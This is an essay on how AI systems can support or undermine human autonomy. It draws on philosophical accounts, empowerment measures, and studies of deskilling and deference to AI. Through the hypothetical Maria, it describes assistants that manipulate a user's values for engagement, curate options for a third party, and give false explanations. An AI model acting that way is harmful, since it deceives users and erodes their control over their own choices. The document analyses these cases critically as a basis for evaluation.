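# Empowerment and Human Autonomy as Criteria for Judging How AI Systems Influence People

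## What autonomy is and when influence respects it

Autonomy, or self-direction, is a person's capacity to form her own values and judgements and to act on them. It is central to moral and political philosophy, where it underlies the requirement of informed consent in medicine and the usual case against paternalism. It is also now standard in guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI). The European Commission's expert group on AI put respect for human autonomy first among the four principles of its 2019 guidelines. People ask AI systems for advice about their health, money and relationships, and increasingly let them act on their behalf, so these systems affect what people believe, what they choose and what they are able to do. Philosophers have proposed criteria for distinguishing influence that helps people run their own lives from influence that makes them less able to. Separately, researchers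 in information theory, control theory and machine learning have developed measures of how much control a person has over what happens, and have begun to train AI systems using them.

Suppose Maria, a nurse, asks an AI assistant whether to leave her hospital job. The assistant could tell her something she did not know, that resigning before April would cost her part of her pension. It could ask what she would miss about the ward and lay her answers out side by side. It could recommend that she leave and give its reasons. It could show her only five of forty vacancies, with no way to see the rest. It could bring up her debts in every reply, because its developers trained it to keep users talking and worried users talk more. Over a year of daily conversations, it could lead her to care more about rank and less about patients, even though no one would object to any single reply. Or Maria could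 hand the matter over, and the assistant would write her job applications and resignation letter by itself.

All of these would affect what Maria does, and so would a talk with her sister, so influence does not by itself threaten autonomy. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman starts from the premise that no one is self-made and that everyone's values are explained partly by things outside them. The accounts of autonomy differ over what else has to be true.

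### Endorsing one's own desires

Most later accounts of autonomy start from Frankfurt's, which concerns how a person relates to her own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) called a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have (or be rid of) such a desire a second-order desire. He used "will" for the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act. She has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be her will. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them. The doctor has a second-order desire but no matching second-order volition, because he does not want the craving to make him take the drug.

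Frankfurt's best-known illustration is a pair of addicts with the same physical craving. One hates the craving and fights it, but always loses. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, takes the drug and never asks whether he wants to be moved by the desires that move him. The unwilling addict's desire is literally his own, but he has sided against it, so he can sensibly complain that it moves him against his will. On this view, freedom of the will is having the will one wants, which differs from freedom of action, or doing what one wants. Frankfurt adds that a person whose will matches her second-order volitions can still feel the lack of a free will if she realises that the match is luck and not her own doing. Maria would be in roughly that position if an assistant quietly steered her away from the late-night salary comparisons she wishes she did not want to make.

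Gerald Dworkin's early definition of autonomy, quoted in Christman's *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom* (1991), requires that a person identify with her desires, goals and values, and that no outside influence has made this identification alien to her. Dworkin later revised this view. *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones.

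Second-order desires have causes too. If the assistant produced Maria's pride in her new ambition, her endorsement does little to show that the ambition is her own, and a third-order endorsement would raise the same question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) describes this infinite regress objection and another about the word "identify". If identifying with a desire means admitting that one has it, the addict identifies with his craving. If it means approving of the desire, people lack autonomy over every trait they would not defend, which for most people includes their temper. Frankfurt answered the regress objection by arguing that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no further question arises. This ends the regress but does not explain where the commitment came from, and Frankfurt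 acknowledged that a person may form her second-order volitions capriciously, on any basis or none.

### How the desire came about

Christman therefore moved the test from the structure of a person's desires to their history. His example is a woman whose upbringing taught her that women should never be more than humble companions to their husbands. She moves to a society full of other openings. Her abusive husband tells her that she can go whenever she likes, and she wants to stay. Nothing restrains her except desires that she never had a chance to examine against reasonable alternatives. For Christman she is not self-governing, and he proposes that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if four things hold:

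1. She was in a position to think about the process that gave her the desire.
2. She did not resist this process when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she done so.
3. Her lack of resistance did not come from something that inhibits reflection, such as drugs or emotional stress, unless she autonomously chose to expose herself to it.
4. Her reflection, and the set of desires she ends up with, are minimally rational, which for Christman chiefly means free of inconsistency.

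Christman's test concerns a person's attitude to how her desire formed. A woman may fall in love with someone she would once have hoped never to love, and the love is still her own if she doesn't object to how it came about. The test is oddly strict in some cases. Christman's own desire to sleep after a short night fails it, because he would rather keep working and can't resist the desire however well he understands his body. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, noticed that a slightly earlier version of the test required only past reflection to be rational. A desire that Maria formed sensibly years ago, when the ward had enough staff, could therefore pass even if it makes no sense now. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he meant the rationality condition to cover the present as well.

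This is the most useful of the philosophical accounts for judging influence, because it lets us ask Maria whether she would object if she saw how she came to her preference. If the pension rules changed her mind, she can look back on that without discomfort. If she found out that a recruitment agency had paid to choose the five vacancies, she would probably be angry and start her search again. But the account depends heavily on what she would have done had she looked, which nobody observes. Another limitation is that the reflection-inhibiting factors Christman names cloud the mind, whereas a one-sided list of vacancies limits what Maria has to think about while leaving her mind clear.

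### Options and other people

Someone with nothing to choose between could still count as autonomous on Frankfurt's and Christman's accounts. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), described the autonomous person as part author of her own life, and he also took her surroundings into account. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, list his three conditions for autonomy as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation.

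Raz's example of a man who has fallen into a pit shows why autonomy needs a separate condition for options. In Wall's account of the case in *Autonomy and Options*, nobody pushed or tricked the man, so his independence is intact, and his mind works as well as ever. He still cannot lead his life on his own terms. Wall also imagines someone who has almost no options but happens to get the life she would have picked. She is content, but Wall thinks her life lacks something because she has no control over whether she gets what she values. In another of his cases, someone deliberates over a range of choices, settles on one, and later learns that it was the only one open to her. Her deliberation, however careful, is not enough for autonomy, which also depends partly on what would have happened had she decided otherwise.

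More options are not always better, for two reasons Wall gives. First, people lead their own lives partly by making binding commitments, such as marriage, which they could not do if autonomy required every option to stay open. Second, some options entice a person away from what she had planned, like the sirens' song in the story of Ulysses, and adding one can leave her less in charge. So the quality of the options matters as well as their number and variety, and Wall measures quality both by how the options look from the person's own point of view and by what they are really worth. Raz held that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good, and that bad options add nothing to it. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds both claims too strong, and Wall argues that some people need access to bad options to have an adequate range.

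John Stuart Mill condemned the polygamous marriages of Mormon women as a form of slavery while granting that the women entered them freely. Wall asks whether those women lived autonomous lives. They did if an autonomous life is one that a person autonomously chose, but not if it is one in which she goes on making her own decisions. Wall adopts the second conception because the first ignores all the autonomy given up later. The same question applies to assistants. Maria might decide, with a clear head and full information, to let the assistant run her career from now on. That decision is hers, but whether her career is still hers afterward depends on how much she can still see, question and take back.

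Philosophers who defend relational accounts hold that some reliance on others is part of autonomy, and they object to the picture of the autonomous person as someone who needs nobody. People learn from and with others to reason, to trust their own judgement and to want particular things, and many of the options worth having, such as a marriage or a profession, exist only because others sustain them. Raz partly shares this view. Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, quotes his remark that autonomy is "in part a social ideal", because independence describes a proper relation between people. Paul Benson argues that an autonomous person must trust her own capacity to decide, and others can strengthen or weaken that trust. A patient relies on her therapist, who has a duty to help her recover the ability to manage for herself. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) contrasts this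 relationship with mental-health chatbots, which do not reproduce it.

This kind of reliance differs from dependence. A person depends on an AI system when she can do less without it than she could before relying on it, or could no longer manage if it failed or was withdrawn. Even dependence is not always a problem. A programmer may give up some ability to write code alone but produce better code with an AI assistant than she ever did without one, and Buijsman and colleagues think this may be unproblematic. They are much more concerned about people losing the ability to make decisions in their own field, or control over their own values.

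Some relational accounts also add substantive conditions. They hold that a person who lives under someone else's command is not autonomous, however freely she agreed to it. The standard objection, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that this limits autonomy to people whose way of life the theorist approves of. Demanding criteria have also led people in the past to class members of oppressed groups as non-autonomous, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and that classification invites others to decide for them. An assistant that applied such a criterion to Maria would have had a reason to overrule her. A minimal standard that nearly all adults meet is the right one for deciding whether to respect her choice, while the more demanding accounts are better suited to judging what the assistant did to her.

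### Two kinds of risk

AI guidelines often refer to autonomy, but the meaning of the term varies. Some guidelines forbid manipulation and deception, while others call for human control over automated systems. The philosopher Carina Prunkl explains the disagreement by dividing autonomy into two dimensions. The internal dimension is authenticity, which means that a person's beliefs, values and motives are her own and not the product of manipulative or distorting influence. The external dimension is agency, which means that she can make choices that matter to her life and carry them out. Agency requires real freedoms and opportunities. An assistant that reshapes a user's ambitions threatens her authenticity, while a hospital that lets software reject job applications with no route of appeal threatens the applicants' agency. These threats need different remedies, since a ban on manipulative design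 would not help a rejected applicant.

Prunkl also separates AI systems that serve as tools from those that behave as agents. In an experiment published in 2014, researchers altered Facebook users' feeds to show mostly positive or mostly negative posts, and the users' own posts shifted in the same direction. The software was a tool because the researchers had fixed both the end and the means. Prunkl's hypothetical example of an agent involves two self-driving cars on a narrow lane. Adam, in the front car, is nervous and keeps braking, except when the car behind is so close that he fears a collision. The designers of the car behind trained it to arrive quickly, and it learns to tailgate him, though nobody chose that method. YouTube's recommender falls between the two. Its operators set it to maximise viewing time, and they tolerated the result when it arrived at increasingly extreme videos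 by itself. Rules about use can deal with cases like the Facebook experiment, but the tailgating car also needs safety work on the system itself.

Maria's case can help distinguish autonomy from agency, freedom and welfare, which people often confuse with it. Suppose the hospital supplies her assistant, which has spent a year feeding her stories of nurses who left and regretted it, and she now wants to stay. She is free to leave, because no contract holds her and other hospitals are hiring. She has plenty of agency, since she set out to become ward manager and succeeded. Her welfare has risen too, as she is better paid and sleeps well. But she would be appalled to learn how she came to want this life, so by Christman's test her desire to stay is not autonomous.

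Changing the details of Maria's case helps distinguish autonomy from freedom of action, agency and welfare. In one version, she decides for her own reasons to leave, unaware that a clause in her contract bars her from every hospital in the region. Frankfurt's point applies here, since her will is as free as before but she has lost her freedom of action. In a second version, there is no such clause, but she can no longer write an application or prepare for an interview without an assistant, and the assistant is down. She is free to leave but lacks the agency to do it. In a third, she leaves by her own judgement and efforts for a job that makes her miserable. Only her welfare has suffered, and an assistant that had blocked the move for her own good would have protected her welfare by overriding her autonomy.

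These distinctions are harder to test in a product than to illustrate with a story. Prunkl contrasts autonomy with fairness, for which researchers have devised many statistical measures. All of these measures have problems, but a developer can pick one and check whether an algorithm meets it. Autonomy has had no comparable measure that would let a designer establish that one version of an assistant supports it better than another. Prunkl suggests looking to psychology, where self-determination theory already has empirical measures of one conception of autonomy. She expects authenticity to be especially hard to measure because it depends so much on the person's own experience.

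### When influence changes what people want

User satisfaction is not a reliable sign that a system respected people's wishes if the system can alter those wishes. Developers can collect ratings to measure whether people get what they want, but a user may be satisfied because the system changed what they wanted.

One way to bring a person's preferences and her situation into line is to change the preferences. Jon Elster illustrates this with the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides he did not want them. Philosophers call this adaptive preference formation, and feminist writers have described it in people who come to embrace the oppressive conditions they live under. Recommender systems produce an everyday form of it. They have to filter because nobody could look through everything on a large platform, and experiments by Adomavicius and colleagues found that people's ratings of videos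 move towards the ratings an algorithm shows them.

Suppose Maria would rate leaving her job at 7 out of 10 today and staying at 4. After a year in which the assistant praises seniority, she would rate staying at 9 and leaving at 3. If the developer scores the assistant by her satisfaction at the end of the year, it gets 9 for persuading her to stay and 7 for helping her leave with her values unchanged. Training on that score favours changing her values, even though staying rates only 4 by the preferences she started with.

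Her starting preferences are not a safe standard either. Maria might discover on a new ward that she likes running a team, and an assistant tied to her old ratings would keep arguing against it. According to Wall, people have an interest in carrying out their plans and resisting temptation, but also in staying open to new ways of living, some of which will tempt them. A third possible standard is what she would endorse on reflection, but it needs something like Christman's conditions on how she came to hold her values, because the Maria of next year may sincerely endorse her new ones.

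An evaluator therefore has to look at the process that changed Maria's preferences, not just at her preferences on a single date. This raises the question of hidden influence, or manipulation. The evaluator can also look at what Maria is still able to do if she comes to want something else. A person who can reach many different outcomes is in a better position to act on a change of mind, whatever caused it. The formal measures take this second approach. They are much more relevant to agency than to authenticity, because they can show that Maria is able to leave but not whether the wish to leave is her own.

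### States, actions and bits

The formal measures share a few terms, which a light switch can illustrate. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the light being on or off. An *action* is something the person can do, such as putting the switch up or down. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "if the light is off, put the switch up nine times in ten".

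The unit of measurement is the *bit*. Learning that something with probability p has happened yields log₂(1/p) bits of information, so the result of a fair coin toss yields one bit, and news of something that was certain yields none. *Entropy* is the average over all the possible outcomes, and it measures how uncertain one is before looking:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right.

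*Mutual information* is how much, in bits, knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and the state S that follows it,

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the state that remains, on average, once one knows the action. Let Maria put the switch up or down with equal probability, and compare four lights.

| The light | Uncertainty about the light | Uncertainty left once the switch position is known | Mutual information |
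|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the switch | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Disconnected, always off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flickers at random, ignoring the switch | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Follows the switch nine times in ten | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The flickering light has zero mutual information, the same as the dead light, because none of its variation comes from Maria. It varies as much as the working light does, so counting only how many different things happen in the room would give those two the same score.

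Mutual information measures association, which can exist without control. Suppose that a neighbour's timer turns Maria's light on at dusk and off at dawn, and that Maria moves her dead switch up and down at the same times. The switch and light always agree, so observations spread evenly over day and night would show one full bit of mutual information. To discover that the switch does nothing, someone would have to intervene by setting it independently of Maria's routine and checking whether the light changes.

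The mutual information also depends on Maria's policy. If she always leaves the switch up, it is zero even when the wiring is perfect, because her action never varies. *Effective empowerment* is the mutual information under her actual behaviour, while *empowerment* is the most she could achieve by varying her actions, which information theorists call the channel capacity. In this example, her effective empowerment is zero and her empowerment is one bit.

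## How dependence on AI changes what people can do for themselves

Skills fade without practice, so how much Maria can do without her assistant depends partly on how she has been using it. If she hands over her job applications to it for a year, she may have more options than before while it is running and fewer when it is down. People's performance with an assistant can improve while their performance without it gets worse, so a study that measures only one may give the wrong idea about the other.

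### How delegation feeds itself

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Maria takes an hour to write an application letter. An AI assistant drafts one in a minute and she spends twenty minutes checking it, so delegating saves her 39 minutes. After a year of writing no letters herself, she would need an hour and a half to write one. She has also become worse at spotting a weak letter, so she checks each draft for only five minutes. Delegating now saves her 84 minutes, though the assistant has not improved. She therefore has more reason to delegate the next letter, and perhaps her interview preparation too.

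Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest two reasons why going back to unaided work gets harder. One is that people who are used to getting answers in seconds come to expect tasks to take seconds, so the same work feels like more effort than before. The other is that they stop finding out what they can do alone, and so give up sooner. Buijsman and colleagues collect studies of skill and confidence at work. In some, doctors who had relied on decision-support systems became less confident in their own diagnoses, which would make it harder for them to reject a bad suggestion. In another, auditors who had mostly worked with support software were worse at audit tasks than similarly experienced colleagues.

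*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) proposes a threshold beyond which people find it very hard to return to working alone, and that they may eventually prefer being dependent. The paper presents a theory without new data. The experiments each test one or two steps of the process, mostly over minutes, and none follows the same people through every step.

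Losing a skill is only one way to depend on an assistant. Maria might still write excellent letters but accept the assistant's career recommendations without checking them, which is deference in judgement. She might feel unable to face a bad shift without talking to it, which is emotional reliance. Or one company might hold all her notes and drafts in a form that no other assistant can use, which is lock-in to a provider. These problems need different remedies and different tests. Practice would restore a lost writing skill, but to escape lock-in she needs a way to take her data elsewhere. Testing Maria without the assistant would reveal a lost skill but could miss deference, because she could pass easily and go back to deferring the next day.

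### Learning with an assistant

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested AI tutoring in mathematics with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. One group practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, another with a version designed to protect their learning, and a third without AI. The trial covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Practice grades were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the tutoring version than without AI.

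When the researchers then took the chatbots away, students who had used the ordinary one scored 17% lower on a test than those who had never had AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reported that students who had used the tutoring version, which gave hints and withheld answers, did about as well as those who had practised alone. So the hints largely prevented the harm, but the tutor users' much better practice grades did not carry over to the test. A school that looked only at the practice grades would have thought the tutor had more than doubled what its students learned.

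Liu and colleagues also measured performance with AI and after its removal, in three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Each session lasted about 15 minutes. One group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the model had been given the solutions. A control group worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so the researchers treat skipping as a measure of giving up.

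| Task | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably inflated because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants in the AI group could pass by asking the AI. In the second experiment, they screened people with a pretest before anyone had AI. The gap in solved problems fell from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that people solve fewer problems after using AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give up more often. Some participants may also have skipped problems because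 they were irritated at losing a useful tool. The control groups in the later experiments lost a sidebar too, but it contained only solutions they had already seen or general test-taking tips, so they had less reason to be irritated.

How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. All three groups had similar scores and skip rates on the pretest. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task in ways an easy pretest did not pick up.

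Fifteen minutes is too short a time for students to forget how to do fractions. The AI users mostly missed the practice that the control group got, and learning less than classmates is different from losing a skill. A student becomes dependent later if she takes on work that requires the skill and can do it only with AI.

This can happen at work as well as at school. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with software developers learning an unfamiliar Python library. According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, the 52 participants, mostly junior engineers, had 35 minutes to build two features. One group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code at any time, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the other group. The gap was largest on debugging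 questions, which test the ability to find and explain faults. The AI group finished coding about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers watched screen recordings to see how participants used the assistant. Four participants had it write everything. They finished fastest, in about 19 and a half minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four started with a question or two but had handed over all the coding by the end of the session, and they averaged 35%. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They averaged 65% and took 22 minutes, so they understood much more and were only slightly slower. These groups are tiny and self-selected, and the quiz came straight after the task, so it did not measure what anyone remembered a month later.

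Most research on AI in schools cannot show cause and effect. Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted 1,686 papers in Stanford's research repository at the end of June 2026, but the November edition of Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) identifies only 52 causal studies, up from 20 in the March edition. The March edition included no studies of AI tools for students in American schools. The November edition adds five, but the reviewers warn against generalising from them. The March edition found that students often do better while they have AI, but that the gains can weaken or disappear when they are tested without it. According to Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom*, the OECD's 2026 review of digital education found that the gains sometimes reverse. The Turkish result fits this pattern.

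### Doctors who already have the skill

The best-known evidence on whether people lose skills they already have comes from colonoscopy. Doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the standard measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and then used it only on some days. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

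The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was over 27 years, so it is hard to believe that they forgot how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors were paying less attention, which could be reversed sooner than a loss of skill.

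But the study was observational, and the patients examined before and after AI arrived may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The drop in detection did remain after the researchers allowed for age and sex. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also lower than their rate before the system arrived. AI may have made up for only part of the skill it had eroded, or the new patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, which matter most, did not change.

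A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched colonoscopies. In the rooms without AI, doctors with high initial detection rates improved, and those with low initial rates stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the study covered a single centre, did not look at beginners, and had developers of the AI system on the research team. Both studies measured how doctors who used AI at other times performed without it, and together they leave open whether using AI weakens doctors' unaided skill.

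How much doctors rely on the system may explain some of the difference. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists. Those early in their careers tended to respond to every alert, those in mid-career used the system as a check in the background, and most of the oldest had switched it off because the false alarms distracted them. These are self-reports from a small sample, but if the pattern holds, the doctors who rely on AI the most are the ones who still have the most to learn.

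### Accepting wrong answers

Deference appears while people are still using the AI. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the result. In three experiments with 1,372 people, they used short problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

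In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some problems and confidently give a tempting wrong answer on others. People consulted it on just over half of the problems. When it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. People working alone got 46% of the problems right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% when it was wrong. They were also more confident than those working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were false.

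The 80% figure overstates how much judgement people gave up. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, and those working alone got more than half of the problems wrong, so many who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake anyway. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is better evidence because it shows that wrong advice misled people who would otherwise have been right. Trusting the chatbot was not foolish, since nobody had warned them it might be rigged, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system that is usually better can be the best policy.

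People check a chatbot's answers more when they have a reason to. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other participants. They still accepted more than half, and most real decisions don't come with such immediate feedback. Participants who said they trusted AI more were also more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave did not test whether people reasoned worse after the chatbot was gone, so the experiments show that people deferred to it, but not that they lost any skill.

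### Attachment and lock-in

These sources offer much less evidence on emotional reliance, and it comes from users' own accounts. Buijsman and colleagues cite research on Replika, a companion chatbot, in which some users said they could no longer go for a walk without it or that it had replaced their contact with other people. These reports show that some users become strongly attached, but not how common this is or whether the chatbot caused their isolation, since lonely people may be more likely to seek out a companion. Buijsman and colleagues also note wide support for the claim that mental-health chatbots relieve acute distress, while their effect on long-term wellbeing is less clear. A user could feel better after each conversation and still become less able to cope without one.

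People can become locked in to an assistant even if they feel no attachment to it and have lost no skills. Margondai and colleagues point out that a personalised assistant builds up a more detailed model of its user with every exchange, which a calculator never did. After two years, Maria's assistant might hold her work history, her preferences and everything she has said about her colleagues. If the company doubled its price or changed how the assistant behaved, she would have to accept the change or start again with an assistant that had none of this information. Margondai and colleagues base this argument on how the products work and do not measure how often people stay with an assistant for this reason. They say the argument does not apply to systems that retain nothing about their users.

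### When giving up a skill is worth it

People have long given up skills to gain abilities they valued more. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later generations had similar worries about printing and calculators. Most people would not give up writing to get back the memory of an ancient storyteller. Buijsman and colleagues accept that depending on technology for one task often makes people more autonomous overall, because it helps them achieve higher-level goals.

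Margondai and colleagues reply that AI differs from these older tools. Writing replaced memory and the calculator replaced arithmetic, but AI can replace the judgement that people used those tools to support. Many AI products also make more money the more people use them, whereas no one designed calculators to keep people calculating for longer. The first difference is more serious, because someone who can't do long division can still tell that a restaurant bill for two should not come to $4,000, but someone who has let AI replace her judgement may be unable to check its answers.

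Ines, a hypothetical programmer with fifteen years of experience, stopped writing code by hand two years ago and now describes what she wants to an assistant that writes it. She finishes in a week what used to take her two months, and she has started a project of her own she would never have had time for. Gains like this are plausible for experienced people. Anthropic found in an earlier observational study that AI could cut the time for some tasks by 80%, and suggests that AI may speed up work people already know how to do while slowing their learning of anything new. If Ines still decides what to build, she can achieve more of her goals than before, which matters more than being slower at typing loops and functions herself.

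That depends on whether she can still judge the result. Software is easier to check than most things AI produces, because she can run it and write tests that fail visibly. Other users often have no such signals. Buijsman and colleagues compare AI with an MRI scanner, whose operators can see when a patient has failed to hold their breath and know the image will be unreliable. A wrong answer from AI usually looks just like a right one. A program can also pass all its tests and still leak customers' addresses. Somebody has to read the code to catch that, and Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in debugging. But their participants were learning a new library, while Ines spent years finding faults in code before she stopped writing it. She is probably still a good judge, though less so each year if she also stops reading the code.

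Her loss is also likely to be reversible. Margondai and colleagues acknowledge, drawing on a century of memory research, that people relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it. Ines might need a few frustrating weeks to get her fluency back, but she may not have that long when she needs it. She can wait out an afternoon's outage or use another company's assistant. But if the assistant goes down while the hospital system she maintains is giving out wrong drug doses, she has to repair code that she did not write and may never have read. Margondai and colleagues make the same point about aviation and clinical medicine, where the delay while someone relearns a skill is itself the failure. An outage is at least obvious, but if the assistant keeps running and starts making subtle mistakes, Ines needs enough of her old skills to notice that anything is wrong.

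For Ines, then, the trade is probably good, as long as she keeps reading what the assistant writes and someone can take over in an emergency. The same argument is much weaker for a colleague who joined last year and has never written a program without AI. He may produce as much as she does, but he has no old skill to relearn and is less able to tell when the assistant is wrong. Barkun and colleagues suggest that young endoscopists practise both with and without AI so that they learn when to rely on it. A junior programmer could do the same by writing some of his code by hand each week, though his employer would have to accept that he would be slower on those days.

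## How hidden causes and false beliefs weaken a person's control

A person can keep all her skills and still lose control of an outcome because she does not know what it depends on. Suppose Maria applies for a job at another hospital, and its screening software rejects her without giving a reason. Eight entries in her application are incomplete, but only one caused the rejection. Each would take her about a month to complete because she has to get documents from former employers.

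If someone tells her which entry matters, she needs one attempt. If nobody does, she can complete one entry, reapply, and move on to the next if the software rejects her again. The entry that matters is equally likely to be at any position in her order, so on average she needs (1 + 2 + … + 8) / 8 = 4.5 attempts. If the post closes after two months, she is certain to pass the screening with the explanation but has only a one in four chance without it.

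A false explanation can be worse than none. Suppose Maria's assistant confidently names the wrong entry. If she drops the explanation after one failure and works through the other seven entries, she needs five attempts on average, only half an attempt more than with no explanation. But if she keeps believing it, concludes that she filled in the entry badly, and spends the second month redoing it, she has no chance of getting through before the post closes. The hospital's rules and Maria's abilities are the same in all these cases, and only her beliefs differ. She would be in a similar position if someone secretly swapped the functions of two buttons she relied on.

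### Finding out what causes what

Saying that one entry caused the refusal means, roughly, that the decision would be different if Maria changed that entry. This follows the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in different versions. On this account, X causes Y, roughly, if setting X to a different value from outside would change Y.

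The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the account with a barometer. Low air pressure brings storms and also lowers the barometer's reading, so low readings and storms go together, but nobody can start a storm by pushing the needle down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pressure is low on half of all days, and that storms follow on 80% of those days and 10% of the others. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm with probability 0.8. Someone who forces the needle down on a random day should expect one with probability 0.45, the same as on any other day. Pearl writes the difference with a "do" operator:

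P(storm | reading is low) = 0.8

P(storm | do(reading is low)) = 0.45

Pearl calculates the second probability by replacing the equation that makes the reading depend on the pressure with one that sets the reading to a fixed value, leaving all the other equations unchanged.

In Woodward's version, a change to X counts as an intervention for testing its effect on Y only under four conditions:

1. The change alone determines the value of X.
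2. It does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that affects Y by some other route caused the change.
4. It leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from any that lie between X and Y.

A doctor who gives patients a useless pill breaks the second condition if simply being treated makes them feel better. Maria would break the third if she waited to reapply until she heard that the hospital was desperate for nurses. The shortage would then explain both her new application and its success, and she might wrongly credit the certificate she had just renewed.

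Critics object that the account is circular, because it defines causation in terms of intervention, which is itself a causal concept. The usual reply is that testing whether X causes Y requires knowing about other causal relations, such as what made the experimenter act, but not already knowing whether X causes Y. So the account does not reduce causation to anything simpler, but people can still use it to find out what causes what.

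An AI system's explanation can be true and still give a person a false belief about what they can change. An assistant might compare past applicants and tell Maria, correctly, that nurses with a master's degree get through the screening more often. If the software looks only at experience, and experienced nurses are more likely to have one, she could spend two years on a degree that makes no difference.

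### Does understanding bring control?

In *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment* (2024), the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that learning causes and gaining control are closely related. An agent has high empowerment when it can vary its actions and the outcomes vary to match, and interventionists regard exactly these relations as causal. Gopnik concludes that an agent that learns an accurate causal model necessarily gains empowerment, and that an agent that gains empowerment also gains a more accurate model, if only an implicit one. A toddler who discovers that moving a stick moves whatever it touches can later use the stick to pull in a toy. An agent that only looks for novelty may get stuck watching television static, which is always new but which it cannot control.

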